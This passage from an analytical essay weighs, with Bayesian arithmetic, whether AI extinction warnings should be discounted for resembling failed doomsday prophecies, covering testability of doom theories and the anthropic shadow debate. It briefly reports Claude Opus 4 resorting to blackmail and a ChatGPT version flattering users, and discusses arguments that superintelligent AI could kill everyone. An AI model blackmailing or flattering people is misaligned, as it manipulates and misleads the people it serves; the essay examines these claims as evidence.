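In the eight true cases, this minimum is 0.50 for imminence, 0.63 for urgency, 0.38 for the small group and 0.88 for calls to act. A critic who compares the true warnings only with religious prophecies gets the same figures, because all three prophecies had every feature. Even with this comparison, which favours the critic most, an urgent warning keeps nearly two-thirds of its original odds of being true.

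The limit is only as reliable as the rate it comes from. The observed rate for imminence, four in eight, is compatible with a true rate as low as 22%, in which case a near date could cut the odds to about a fifth of what they were. The limit also doesn't restrict how far the odds can fall for a warning with all four features, since none of the eight true warnings had them all. A critic can always describe the resemblance so narrowly that no true warning fits, but then fewer AI warnings will fit too. Coxon's warning might have all four features, but the general claim that AI poses a serious risk of extinction does not, because too many researchers share it.

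### Features that occur together

It is tempting to multiply the ratios for separate features. If each of four features had a ratio of 2/3, multiplying them would give 16/81, or about 0.20, and a warning with a 10% prior probability would fall to 2.1%. This is correct only if the features are independent among true warnings and also independent among false ones. In general, the probability of two features among true warnings is

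P(F₁ and F₂ | T) = P(F₁ | T) × P(F₂ | F₁ and T)

and the same holds for false warnings. If the four features always occur together, then anyone who has seen the first already knows that the others are there. The second factor is 1 in both groups, and so are the third and fourth. The ratio stays at 2/3, and the warning falls from 10% to 6.9%.

Doctors face the same problem. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* gives the example of a painful, swollen, red knee. All three symptoms can be signs of the same inflammation, so a program that counts each as separate evidence can badly distort the diagnosis. *Honey authenticity*, a paper on how laboratories should report tests for adulterated honey, recommends that, as a precaution, analysts count only one of two strongly correlated findings.

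Independence matters more as the list of resemblances grows. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* gives the example of a rare disease for which a single positive test is negligible evidence, but many positive tests give a firm diagnosis as long as the results are independent of one another once we know whether the patient has the disease. Suppose a critic adds a charismatic founder, a special vocabulary and a promised utopia to the four features. If these traits tend to occur together, the additions provide little new evidence, though the critic may feel that the case is getting stronger.

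In the seventeen cases, multiplying the ratios for separate features can make the resemblance look too damaging or too harmless. The ratios for imminence, urgency and calls to act multiply to 0.59, but the ratio for warnings that had all three is 0.75, so multiplying makes the resemblance look too damaging. Adding the small group raises the product to 0.67, but the ratio for warnings that had all four features is 0.16. Multiplying now makes the resemblance look too harmless, because imminence and the small group occurred together in every religious prophecy and in none of the true warnings. This second result depends entirely on three prophecies, but it is the critics' best evidence in these tables.

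### What a sincere warner would do anyway

Anyone who sincerely believes that a disaster is close and preventable will sound urgent and call for action, whether or not they are right. So once we know what a warner believes, their urgency and calls for action add little evidence about whether the belief is true.

All four true warnings of a near danger also had urgency and a call to act, as did six of the seven false ones. The exception was Morgenthau, who thought nothing could be done. Among warnings of a near danger, the likelihood ratio for adding urgency and a call to act is therefore 1/(6/7), or about 1.17, which very slightly favours the warner.

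Urgency would be useful evidence if it distinguished people who sincerely believe their warnings from people with something to sell. Some critics suspect that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem powerful. Alexander answers that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in some cases before the industry existed. That is decent evidence that they are sincere, though sincere people are often wrong, as Miller was.

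People also complain about calm warnings. Wennerberg objects that Hubinger mentions the possible extinction of humanity as if it were "a fun little factoid", and that Shlegeris buries it under dry qualifiers. Wennerberg is criticizing how they communicate and does not conclude that they are wrong. But many readers find it suspicious when someone announces the end of the world calmly, and they cannot consistently count both tones as evidence against a warning. If an urgent tone lowers the probability that a warning is true, a calm tone must raise it, because the probability before hearing the tone is the average of the probabilities after hearing each possible tone, weighted by how likely each tone is. In the earlier example of a thousand warnings, the apocalyptic ones had a 6.9% chance of being true and the calm ones 31%, and the weighted average was 10%.

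Imminence is different, because a date changes what the warner is claiming. A catastrophe that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2100, so the earlier deadline can't be more probable than the later one. If a catastrophe has a 20% chance of happening over the next 50 years, with the same risk each year, the chance that it happens in the first ten years is only 4.4%. A warning about the next decade therefore needs better evidence than one about the next half-century. The volcanologists at Pinatubo had such evidence from their instruments.

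This discount would also apply to a dry engineering report that gave the same date, so it doesn't depend on any resemblance to prophecy. It applies only to the dated claim, and the danger may still be real if the date passes without incident.

Critics should also report forecast dates accurately. In the *AI 2027* scenario, an AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. The psychologist Steven Pinker quotes this passage at the start of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), then writes that the forecasters' most likely year was 2027, "about six weeks from now". The note he draws on, which Palladium reproduces at greater length, is about when companies will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people at most mental work, but a reader of Pinker's essay would take 2027 as the most likely year for extinction. Even for AGI, the forecasters'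 median dates were later, ranging from 2028 to 2032.

### The demand for apocalypses

In an April 2026 essay for Palladium, Ben Landau-Taylor says he thinks there are so many false warnings about technology because "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply".

Landau-Taylor dates this demand to the First World War. In the 1860s some intellectuals worried that industry would run out of coal, but the public took almost no notice. After 1918, people across the West began to fear that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. Later generations have feared radioactive fallout, overpopulation, the exhaustion of minerals, pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and now AI.

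In Landau-Taylor's account, each fear spreads in much the same way. Intellectuals first describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough, and their reasoning is usually sound within its assumptions. Some of them then vividly describe how it could happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions that they carefully state. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat these scenarios without the caveats. The public waits 20 or 30 years for the apocalypse and then loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument. Landau-Taylor thinks the AI warnings make the same unjustified leap from "possible in principle" to "happening soon".

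He undercounts the supply of real dangers. He writes that industry solved the problems of smog, acid rain and ozone-destroying gases, but he also says that most wealthy countries made pollution controls compulsory in the 1970s. At least some of those dangers were real, and people dealt with them after being warned. None of them would have ended civilisation, though, and it seems plausible that demand exceeds supply for predictions that extreme.

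Such demand would mainly lower the prior odds. In the earlier example, 100 of the thousand imaginary warnings were true. If public demand adds 900 false ones, all apocalyptic in style, the share of warnings that are true falls from 10% to 5.3%. The share of false warnings that sound apocalyptic rises only from 90% to 95%, which lowers the likelihood ratio from 0.67 to 0.63. The chance that an apocalyptic-sounding warning is true falls from 6.9% to 3.4%, and nearly all of that drop comes from the prior odds.

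The ratio could even rise, because an audience that wants apocalypses will reward people who describe real dangers in apocalyptic terms. Landau-Taylor says this happened with global warming, when activists and reporters turned projections of a few degrees of warming into predictions of an uninhabitable planet. If true warnings also become more apocalyptic, the style is less useful for telling them from false ones.

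Demand for a story makes a danger's fame weaker evidence that the danger is real. We might otherwise expect a danger to become famous partly because the evidence for it is good. Landau-Taylor notes that engineered pandemics never caused much public anxiety, and suggests that stories of industry destroying itself through hubris appeal to people more. If that is right, the fame of the AI warnings is poor evidence that they are true, though it is not evidence that they are false. Landau-Taylor recommends evaluating predictions "on their technical merits".

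### When better evidence screens off the resemblance

Someone who follows that advice may find that the resemblance no longer matters. Weatherson, in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, takes the definition of this effect from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. C screens off B as evidence for A if

P(A | B) > P(A), but P(A | B and C) = P(A | C)

A detective looks for a suspect's fingerprints because they show the suspect was at the scene. If the detective already knows the suspect was there when the crime happened, the fingerprints add nothing. The same definition applies to evidence against a claim, with the first sign reversed.

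*Argument Screens Off Authority* (Yudkowsky, 2007) applies this to experts. Eliezer Yudkowsky later became the best-known of the people who expect AI to kill everyone, but the essay is about evidence in general. True claims tend to have good arguments for them, and good arguments tend to persuade experts, so an expert's belief is evidence that good arguments exist. Someone who has heard the arguments in full and understood them learns little more from the expert's reputation.

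The style of a warning may work in a similar way. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90% of true warnings and 20% of false ones have good arguments. Suppose also that 50% of warnings with good arguments sound apocalyptic, compared with 90% of those with bad arguments. Then 54% of true warnings and 82% of false ones sound apocalyptic, a likelihood ratio of 0.66. A reader who cannot judge the arguments should lower a 10% prior to 6.8% if the warning sounds apocalyptic.

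A reader who can see that the arguments are good should instead multiply the odds by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, which raises the probability from 10% to 33%. The style then doesn't affect the probability, because among warnings with good arguments, half of the true ones and half of the false ones sound apocalyptic. If the arguments are bad, the probability falls to 1.4%, regardless of style. In this example, the quality of the arguments changes the probability far more than the resemblance does, whether the arguments are good or bad.

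Real readers are rarely so sure of their judgment. A critic can say that intelligent people have found earlier doomsday arguments, including Miller's arithmetic, convincing, so a reader who finds the AI arguments convincing should suspect a mistake. The resemblance would then be evidence about the reader's reliability. Weatherson discusses a similar case from the philosopher David Christensen, in which someone solves a logic puzzle and then learns they have taken a drug that impairs most people's reasoning. Christensen thinks this is evidence against their answer. Weatherson replies that it counts against the answer only if the solver's judgment has replaced the original evidence, and argues that it has not, because the premises still entail the conclusion.

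Weatherson's reply works best for a deduction, where the premises settle the matter. The case for AI catastrophe instead depends on estimates and analogies that people can easily misjudge, so it seems reasonable for even a careful reader to discount it somewhat because apocalyptic arguments have misled people before. Yudkowsky similarly concedes that authority never becomes completely irrelevant, because a good expert is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out.

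Scott Alexander and Steven Pinker argued about AI risk itself in the autumn of 2026. Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, challenged Pinker to a public debate on 20 September. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that debates with an audience vote reward "zingers and gotchas". They disagreed mainly about intelligence. Pinker denied that it is a single quantity that can be extrapolated from animals to people to a superintelligence. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

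Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that his argument needs only the common-sense fact that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models is more intelligent than the last. He also cited forecasts from 2022, when models could not reliably add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that later models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they would not. GPT-4 could do the sum, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

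This record favours Alexander on how capable AI would become, but it is much weaker evidence about whether capable AI will kill people, which was also in dispute. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, Hollis Robbins (2026) notes that both men think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it without banning it. She quotes Pinker's description of numerical estimates of extinction as "moods with decimal points". In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don’t Add Up*, a podcast episode with Pinker, Shermer (2026) also asks where such estimates come from and whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. Answers to these questions would be much better evidence than the resemblance to Miller or Camping.

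A reader who cannot answer them can still check the forecasters' track records. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, does this for Yudkowsky. It argues, among other things, that nobody in the early 2000s should have been very confident in a "fast take-off", a sudden jump from modest to overwhelming AI ability, because the arguments had gaps that later writers exposed. Its author later conceded that another of the examples might need more caveats or should be removed. Checking a record also takes judgment, but less than evaluating a theory of machine minds. Someone who can do neither has only cruder signs to rely on, including the resemblance, which then keeps whatever weight the likelihood ratio gives it.

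### The charge that doom theories cannot be tested

We can check a theory's forecasts only if it makes some. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that the leading theory of AI catastrophe makes none. The three founded the AI company Mechanize, and they begin by noting that critics accuse them of endangering the world through their own work. They are criticizing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The book argues that companies using current training methods will produce AIs with goals alien to ours, and that these AIs will kill everyone once they are powerful enough.

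Barnett and colleagues accept that nobody can produce an unfriendly superintelligence as evidence. But they want Yudkowsky and Soares's theory to predict something about the weaker systems we already have, and they think it fits whatever happens. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a chatbot's friendliness is little evidence of its real goals, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could equally suspect a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office of planning to poison everybody. They call this way of arguing closer to theology than science, and say they mean its method of reasoning at length about ideal beings that nobody can observe, not just that it sounds religious.

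This is a better objection than resemblance in style, but Barnett and colleagues weaken it by also writing that the theory would "most naturally predict" that we would catch today's AIs plotting to kill people, and that we rarely if ever do. If the theory makes that prediction, it is testable and the evidence so far counts against it, but today's AIs' good behaviour cannot count against a theory that predicts nothing about them.

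Current AI therefore leaves the probability of a theory of doom at its prior if the theory makes no distinctive predictions. This is a serious problem for anyone who is nearly certain of catastrophe, because raising a probability from 10% to 99% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 891. Someone who had calculated that an asteroid was about to hit the Earth could tell astronomers where to look for it. A person who claims only a 10% risk doesn't need such strong evidence, provided that 10% was a reasonable prior.

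The cookie comparison also depends on the prior. We trust colleagues who bring cookies because we have a lot of experience with colleagues, and very few of them are poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience with AIs that are more capable than people.

Defenders of the doom theories also reply that some of their predictions came true. They expected general-purpose AI that acts on its own within our lifetimes, when many people thought this impossible. That counts against people who doubted such AI was coming. It doesn't help decide between Yudkowsky and people who also expected powerful AI but thought it would turn out well, a group that Barnett and colleagues are close to. Testability is relative to a rival theory, so if the pessimists have predicted nothing that the optimists would deny, the same criticism applies to the optimists.

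Yudkowsky and Soares cite some observations as evidence for their side, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail and a later-corrected version of ChatGPT flattering its users. Barnett and colleagues object that blackmail and flattery are very human vices, so they are no evidence of alien goals. As a commenter on their essay pointed out, having human vices would not make AI safe, because a superintelligent person with selfish goals would be dangerous too. Whether the resulting motives are human or alien, the behaviour is some evidence that companies do not fully control what they train, but much weaker evidence that future systems will kill everyone.

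The complaint that warnings are untestable also conflicts with the complaint that they predict imminent disaster. Palladium reports that Yudkowsky refuses to give dates and condemns estimating when superintelligence will arrive. His warning therefore avoids the second complaint, but a critic can call it untestable. The AI Futures Project and Shlegeris do give dates, which makes their warnings testable but also makes them sound more like Camping's. A critic who wants testable predictions should be slow to count a date against a warning before that date arrives.

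In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025), who takes AI risk seriously, asked readers of the forum LessWrong to reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 comes and things feel basically as they did in June 2025. Valentine guessed that people would then be saying AGI was taking slightly longer than expected but was still just around the corner. Valentine admits the test is vague, and AI has already changed a great deal since the post appeared. Shlegeris's forecast is easier to score. If ordinary life is still going on in November 2027, that will favour a sceptic who put the year's risk near zero over Shlegeris, who put it at 20%, by a ratio of about 1 to 0.8.

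## What humanity's survival says about the rate of extinction

Scoring Shlegeris's forecast by whether ordinary life continues treats survival as evidence that the risk was low. Some people think this is a mistake when the predicted disaster is extinction. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post from the blog Cold Button Issues, responds to Ryan Briggs, a critic who had pointed out that predictions of the world's end have always failed. The post argues that nobody would be alive to check a prediction that came true, so for all we know doomsday preachers may be very good at predicting.

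The post is right that no list of past predictions could include a fulfilled prediction of human extinction. Its claim that we therefore underestimate the risk is much less clear. The reply also applies to fewer failed predictions than it seems to. Of the nine false warnings in the earlier count, only Miller's and Camping's would have left nobody on Earth to record the outcome. Martin's flood and Ehrlich's famine would have left most of the world alive.

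### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) put the idea into mathematical form in *Anthropic Shadow*. They studied observation selection, the effect by which some outcomes cannot appear in the record because nobody would be left to record them. They call the catastrophes that this effect hides from us the anthropic shadow.

Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, such as the eruption of a supervolcano at some time in the past. P is the probability that it happened, and Q is the probability that humanity would survive it. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it happened, given that people are here now, is

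PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The numerator is the probability that the volcano erupted and people survived. The denominator adds the probability that it never erupted, 1 − P, to give the total probability that people survived.

Suppose that the probability of an eruption, P, is 0.5 and the probability that people survive one, Q, is 0.1, and imagine 200 planets like ours. The volcano erupts on 100 of them, and people survive on 10 of those. People also live on the 100 planets without an eruption, so 10 of the 110 inhabited planets, or about 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true probability of an eruption was 50%, or 5.5 times as high. The gap widens as eruptions become deadlier. If nobody could survive one, no inhabited planet would have an eruption in its past, however common eruptions were. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that estimates based on history deserve "no confidence" for events that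 would certainly wipe us out.

"Anthropic Shadow: Observation Selection Effects and Human Extinction Risks" argues that the shadow affects hazards that could have destroyed our ancestors and whose frequency scientists estimate mainly from traces on Earth, such as supervolcanoes and the impacts of asteroids and comets. Nobody will ever find a crater showing that an object 100 kilometres wide hit the Earth in the last million years, because such an impact would have prevented us from existing. Evidence from beyond Earth reduces the problem. For instance, astronomers can count exploding stars in other galaxies, which never threatened our ancestors.

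### Two attempts to correct for the shadow

An earlier paper, Tegmark and Bostrom's *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), tried to estimate the rate of the deadliest catastrophes without relying on our survival. It considered vacuum decay, a speculative event in which empty space drops to a lower energy and a bubble of destruction spreads at the speed of light. Some people feared that particle colliders might trigger it. Physicists had answered that cosmic rays constantly cause more violent collisions, and that the Earth has survived them for billions of years. Tegmark and Bostrom thought this answer gave a false sense of security, because observers always find themselves in places that have not yet been destroyed.

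Tegmark and Bostrom used the age of the Earth to estimate how often such catastrophes happen. If catastrophes strike a region of space once every τ years on average, the region has a probability of e^(−t/τ) of surviving for a time t. When τ is short, few regions last long, so most observers will live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Tegmark and Bostrom combined the survival formula with an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date. They found that if τ were below 1.1 billion years, an observer would have less than one chance in a thousand of living on a planet that formed as late as ours. Catastrophes of this kind therefore happen at most about once in a billion years. The result also limits the danger from colliders, because the same kinds of particle collisions happen more often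 in nature. It does not limit the danger from technologies with no natural counterpart.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used the age of our species, at least 200,000 years, to limit the plausible risk of extinction from natural causes. They assumed that this risk was constant. At a risk of 1 in 87,000 a year, humanity would have had one chance in ten of lasting this long. At 1 in 14,000, it would have had about one chance in a million. They concluded that the risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year and probably below 1 in 87,000. If one counts from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, the risk is probably below 1 in 870,000 a year.

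They then checked whether the shadow could have biased their bounds. A species may need a long time to develop language and science, and until then it cannot study its own past. If this development happens by chance, with the same probability each year, the bounds loosen by at most a factor of about two, even if it would normally take billions of years. This is because, if extinction were frequent, the few species that developed science would have done so unusually fast and would have a short history, whereas ours is long.

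The bounds fail only if science needs a nearly fixed period of almost 200,000 years to develop. In that case, everyone able to ask the question would have a long history behind them, regardless of the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed timetable implausible because people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. They also looked at species whose extinction would not have prevented our existence. Fossils suggest that at most about two mammal species in a million die out each year, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Both figures are consistent with their bounds.

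### Thomas's supervolcano

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there was nothing to correct. Thomas uses a slightly richer version of the volcano model, in which an eruption occurs before each generation with probability P and people survive each eruption with probability Q. Jack, who belongs to the nth generation, knows Q and wants to estimate P. He finds from the geological record that eruptions came before a certain share of the generations. People must have survived all of these eruptions, since Jack exists. Thomas thinks that if n is large, Jack should be confident that P is close to the share he found.

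The shadow seems convincing partly because of an analogy with fishing. Sarah fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. She can learn nothing about small fish from her catch, because the net could not have held any. In the same way, it seems, Jack can learn nothing about fatal eruptions from his history.

Thomas changes the example so that Sarah knows somebody designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. The net's large holes are then good evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either version, but she learns something about them only in Thomas's. So an observation can be evidence even if the observer could not have seen anything different. Jack is in the same position as Sarah in Thomas's version. Once he knows that he belongs to the nth generation, he learns nothing more from the absence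 of fatal eruptions, but a line of n generations is itself evidence that fatal eruptions are rare.

Thomas then compares Jack with Jacob, who flips a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. Jacob's dog has a known chance of barking whenever it sees heads, and it happens never to bark. Jacob can ignore the dog's silence because, once he has counted the heads, the probability of that silence depends on the count and not on the coin's bias.

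Jill lives on Mars, where there are no eruptions, and studies the Earth. She could have discovered that everyone on Earth was dead, so no part of Earth's history is in shadow for her. She can estimate P from the eruptions just as Jacob estimates the coin's bias from the heads. Jack and Jill can know the same facts about the Earth. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why that should affect anyone's estimate of how often volcanoes erupt.

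The algebra is short. The probability of k eruptions in n generations, all of them survivable, is

(number of possible orders) × P^k × (1 − P)^(n−k) × Q^k

The factor Q^k is the same for every value of P, so it cancels when we compare two values. The rest is the formula for a coin that lands heads k times in n flips.

We can use numbers to see that the two effects cancel. Suppose Q is again 0.1 and Jack finds one eruption in 11 generations. He compares the observed rate, 1/11, with a rate of 1/2, which is 5.5 times as high.

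| Evidence | Rate it favours | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody died out in 11 generations | 1/11 | 281 to 1 |
| One eruption, given that nobody died out | 1/2 | 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 1/11 | 72 to 1 |

A coin that landed heads once in 11 flips would also favour 1/11 over 1/2 by 72 to 1. In Thomas's view, Ćirković and colleagues considered only the evidence in the middle row. Their factor of 5.5 is correct for someone who already knows that the rate is 1/2 and wants to predict how many eruptions survivors will find. It does not justify multiplying the rate that survivors find by 5.5.

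If Thomas is right, the existence of observers is itself evidence of a low extinction rate, and the two earlier studies were too cautious because they took it for granted. The original bounds of Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then need no correction, even if science takes a fixed 200,000 years to develop. The limit for vacuum decay also becomes stricter. At 95% confidence, Tegmark and Bostrom put the average time between such events at no less than 2.5 billion years, and Thomas's method raises this minimum to about 4.5 billion.

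### Which observers to count

Defenders of the anthropic shadow can answer that being alive is different from noticing that a dog didn't bark, because nobody can observe their own absence. Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier post that reached much the same conclusion as Thomas, tests this with Russian roulette. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival is no evidence, the player still has no idea which gun they hold and should not mind switching for a second round. But a player who always switches has about one chance in 1,000 of surviving both rounds, while one who keeps the same gun has about one in two. Jonas Moss, a commenter who had argued that we must take our existence as given, accepted after some discussion that this looked incoherent, but was still uneasy about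 pretending we could have observed our own non-existence.

In the comments on *Don’t Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a defender of the anthropic shadow imagined an assassin who kills everyone whose coin lands heads more often than its true average. A survivor who knew about the assassin would realise that their own count of heads was probably too low. That is correct, but only because the assassin's choice of victims depends on the coin's true bias. Whether a volcano kills people does not depend on whether it has erupted more or less often than expected.

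A better defence of the shadow assumes that the universe contains an enormous number of inhabited planets. Even if catastrophes are common, a few of those planets will be lucky enough to reach our stage of history. It is then practically certain that people at our stage exist somewhere, whether the true rate is high or low, so their existence is not evidence for the low rate. Scientists explain in a similar way why conditions on Earth suit life so well. Most planets are hostile, but there are so many that some had to be suitable, and we could only have appeared on one of those. If this reasoning is sound, the 281 to 1 in the table no longer applies, and the 3.9 to 1 in favour of the higher rate remains.

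Crisford shows that the defence also requires us to reason as if each of us were a random member of a group containing only observers at the same stage of their planet's history. Philosophers call such a group a reference class, though here it consists of observers instead of past cases. If the group also includes people who lived at earlier stages, reaching a late stage is more probable when catastrophes are rare, so our survival is evidence that they are rare. Crisford found no good reason to choose the narrower group, and no clear way to define "the same stage" on planets with different histories.

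The two sides therefore disagree about whether reaching our stage of history supports the theories that made it more probable. It does under the well-known self-indication assumption, which favours any theory that makes one's own existence more likely. This assumption removes the shadow entirely, but it also implies, strangely, that someone with no astronomical evidence should be nearly sure that the universe is crowded. Under the rival self-sampling assumption, people should reason as if they had been picked at random from a reference class, so the answer depends on the class. Thomas relies on neither assumption, only on the ordinary rule that our confidence in an event should match its known chance. Thomas finds it odd that estimating a coin's bias should depend on how many people the coin will bring into existence.

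*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) argues that the choice of reference class does not affect the important conclusions, as long as the class is large enough for the question. By that standard, a class of only the people at exactly our stage looks too small, because it leaves out everyone whose fate would show how often planets reach that stage. *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning* (Burock, 2025) argues that such selection effects can arise for any set of things, so observers need no special rules.

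Alexey Turchin, writing with two anonymous co-authors, still defends the anthropic shadow. They accept that we are more likely to live in a universe where catastrophes are rare, if such a universe exists. If half of all living planets die every 100 million years in one universe and every 200 million years in another, the safer universe has about six million times as many living planets after 4.5 billion years. But they think some danger is common to every habitable planet, whichever universe it is in. That may be true, but it is an assumption about how dangerous planets are that needs support from geology or physics, and our survival is still evidence against it.

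Turchin and the co-authors also warn that a catastrophe may be long overdue, so that a small human action could trigger it. Their main example is runaway global warming. This argument relies on the anthropic shadow, though the world may well be fragile in ways nobody has noticed even if the argument fails. Thomas seems to have the better case overall, because the shadow depends on a very specific choice of reference class that nobody has justified independently.

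### Surviving twenty threats

Suppose humanity has survived twenty independent threats. One theory puts the risk of extinction from each threat at 0.1%, and another puts it at 10%. The probability of surviving all twenty is 0.999²⁰, or 98%, on the first theory and 0.9²⁰, or 12%, on the second. Survival favours the lower risk by about 8 to 1 if we count it as evidence, but it favours neither theory if we take it for granted.

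Other reference classes give different answers. The table assumes that many planets all face the same risk, and that equal numbers of people live in each interval between threats. In the last row, the threats continue forever.

| How one's own survival counts | What surviving twenty threats favours |
|---|---|
| As ordinary evidence | The 0.1% risk, by 8 to 1 |
| As a random draw from people who have survived exactly twenty threats | Neither |
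| As a random draw from people who have survived twenty or fewer | The 0.1% risk, by 3.5 to 1 |
| As a random draw from everyone who will ever live | The 10% risk, by 12 to 1 |

The last row is a version of the doomsday argument. If the risk is low, most people will live long after the twentieth threat, so it would be surprising to find ourselves this early. Few people accept this as a reason to expect disaster. The spread of answers in the table is also a good reason to distrust any conclusion that depends on the choice of class.

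Someone who first thought the two theories equally likely would expect a 5.1% risk from the twenty-first threat if survival were no evidence (a ratio of 1 to 1). If survival favors the safer theory by 8 to 1, their confidence in that theory rises to 89% and the expected risk falls to 1.2%. A critic who cites humanity's long record of survival is therefore making a legitimate argument, but it applies to the next threat only if the previous twenty were real dangers and the next one resembles them. Twenty doomsday dates announced by preachers would be evidence only about how reliable preachers' predictions are.

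### Dangers our ancestors never faced

The bound from the age of our species applies only to risks that have stayed the same or fallen over that time. It is strong evidence about asteroids and supervolcanoes, but it needs some caution even for natural hazards. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, cite risk researcher Seth Baum's objection that the estimate ignores how natural threats might interact with the weaknesses of modern civilisation. For example, air travel can now spread a disease that would once have died out locally.

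For newer dangers, the record is much too short to be reassuring. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. By the method that gave 1 in 87,000 for natural causes, surviving those years makes an annual extinction risk above about 2.8% unlikely, but a risk of 2.8% a year would still give about a 94% chance of extinction within a century. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make a similar point with President Kennedy's estimate that the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis were between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their most cautious limit for natural causes.

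The gravest AI warnings concern systems far more capable than any person, and humanity has not yet lived alongside one. So even if Thomas is entirely right, our survival so far provides almost no direct evidence about this danger. A base rate for it has to come from elsewhere, such as the history of earlier inventions.

### Famine, war and plague

Survivors can check most of the warnings that critics cite, because most of the predicted disasters would have left many people alive. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Even if we treat each death as the loss of a possible observer, the distortion is tiny. If a disaster has a 50% chance of happening (P) and observers have a 95% chance of surviving it (Q), the anthropic shadow formula gives survivors an estimate of 49% instead of 50%.

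Some disasters nearly wiped out whole populations. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite an estimate that epidemics killed 90% of the indigenous people of the Americas after European colonists brought new diseases. For those communities Q was about 0.1, as in the supervolcano example, but historians know about the epidemics because some people survived and outsiders were watching. Those outsiders were in the same position as Jill on Mars, so a local catastrophe can enter the record even if it leaves few survivors or none.

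So observation selection explains little, if any, of why Ehrlich's and Morgenthau's predictions failed. If famine had killed hundreds of millions of people in the 1970s, Ehrlich's warning would be in the table of true warnings. The critics can use such cases, though scoring them still involves ordinary problems, such as accounting for harm that people may have averted.

*Memetic Judo #1*, a post answering people who dismiss AI warnings as doomsday prophecy, tries to use the record of past doomsday predictions as a reason to take those warnings seriously. It notes that a prediction of extinction can be right only once. A section by Will Petillo lists the secular doomsday scenarios that many experts supported. He counts overpopulation as false, and ozone loss, climate change and nuclear war as real threats that people have at least partly averted. He concludes that such scenarios usually describe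 "actual threats to human existence".

Petillo says he was working from memory, and the conclusion goes further than his list. The ozone hole was real, but not every real hazard could kill everybody. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report that two prominent writers on extinction consider the direct risk from climate change very low, and they think a nuclear war would be unlikely to cause extinction by itself. The list somewhat supports the view that dangers with wide expert backing tend to be real, but it doesn't show how often a danger that experts call a threat to the whole species really is one.

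### The missing true warnings of extinction

To weigh the resemblance, one would ideally know how often true warnings of extinction have the apocalyptic features. Nobody can observe this, because if such a warning had come true, nobody would be alive to record it.

Thomas's argument cannot fill this gap. It shows that survival is evidence about how often extinction happens, but not about how a correct warning of extinction would sound. On that question we are like Sarah in the first version of the fishing story, because the record has no true warnings of extinction and would have none whether such warnings were usually frantic or usually calm.

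We can only extrapolate from lesser disasters. In the earlier cases, the likelihood ratio for imminence, urgency and a call to act together was 0.75. The warnings about the two deadliest events, the Second World War and Covid-19, had all three features. If every true warning of extinction also had them, and the rate among false warnings stayed at six in nine, the ratio would be 1/(6/9), or 1.5, and the features would be slight evidence for a warning. But false warnings of extinction may also be more urgent than other false warnings. If they all had the three features, the ratio would range from 0.5, if half of the true warnings had them, to 1, if all of them did.

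ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins mention concerns about widely used chemicals that researchers have linked to falling fertility, though they consider it premature to call these chemicals an extinction threat. If such a chemical did slowly drive humanity extinct, the first correct warning might sound as dry as Lucy Deane's report on asbestos.

The extrapolation is least reliable for warnings from a small group. The true warnings about near dangers had official support, probably because other experts could already see signs of those dangers. An unprecedented danger that could kill everyone the first time it occurs might give no such signs. In that case, the people who were right about it could easily remain a small group until it happened.

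## Choosing a reference class and reaching a probability

To apply a likelihood ratio, a reader needs a prior probability, and most forecasters take theirs from a reference class. Warnings about AI fit several classes with very different base rates. All of the more than 200 dated prophecies in the catalogue that Thelot mentions have either failed or not yet reached their date, while Mazur judged that 18 of 31 public warnings about hazards were valid. So one person could start below 1% and another above 50% without either making an arithmetic mistake.

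### One claim, many classes

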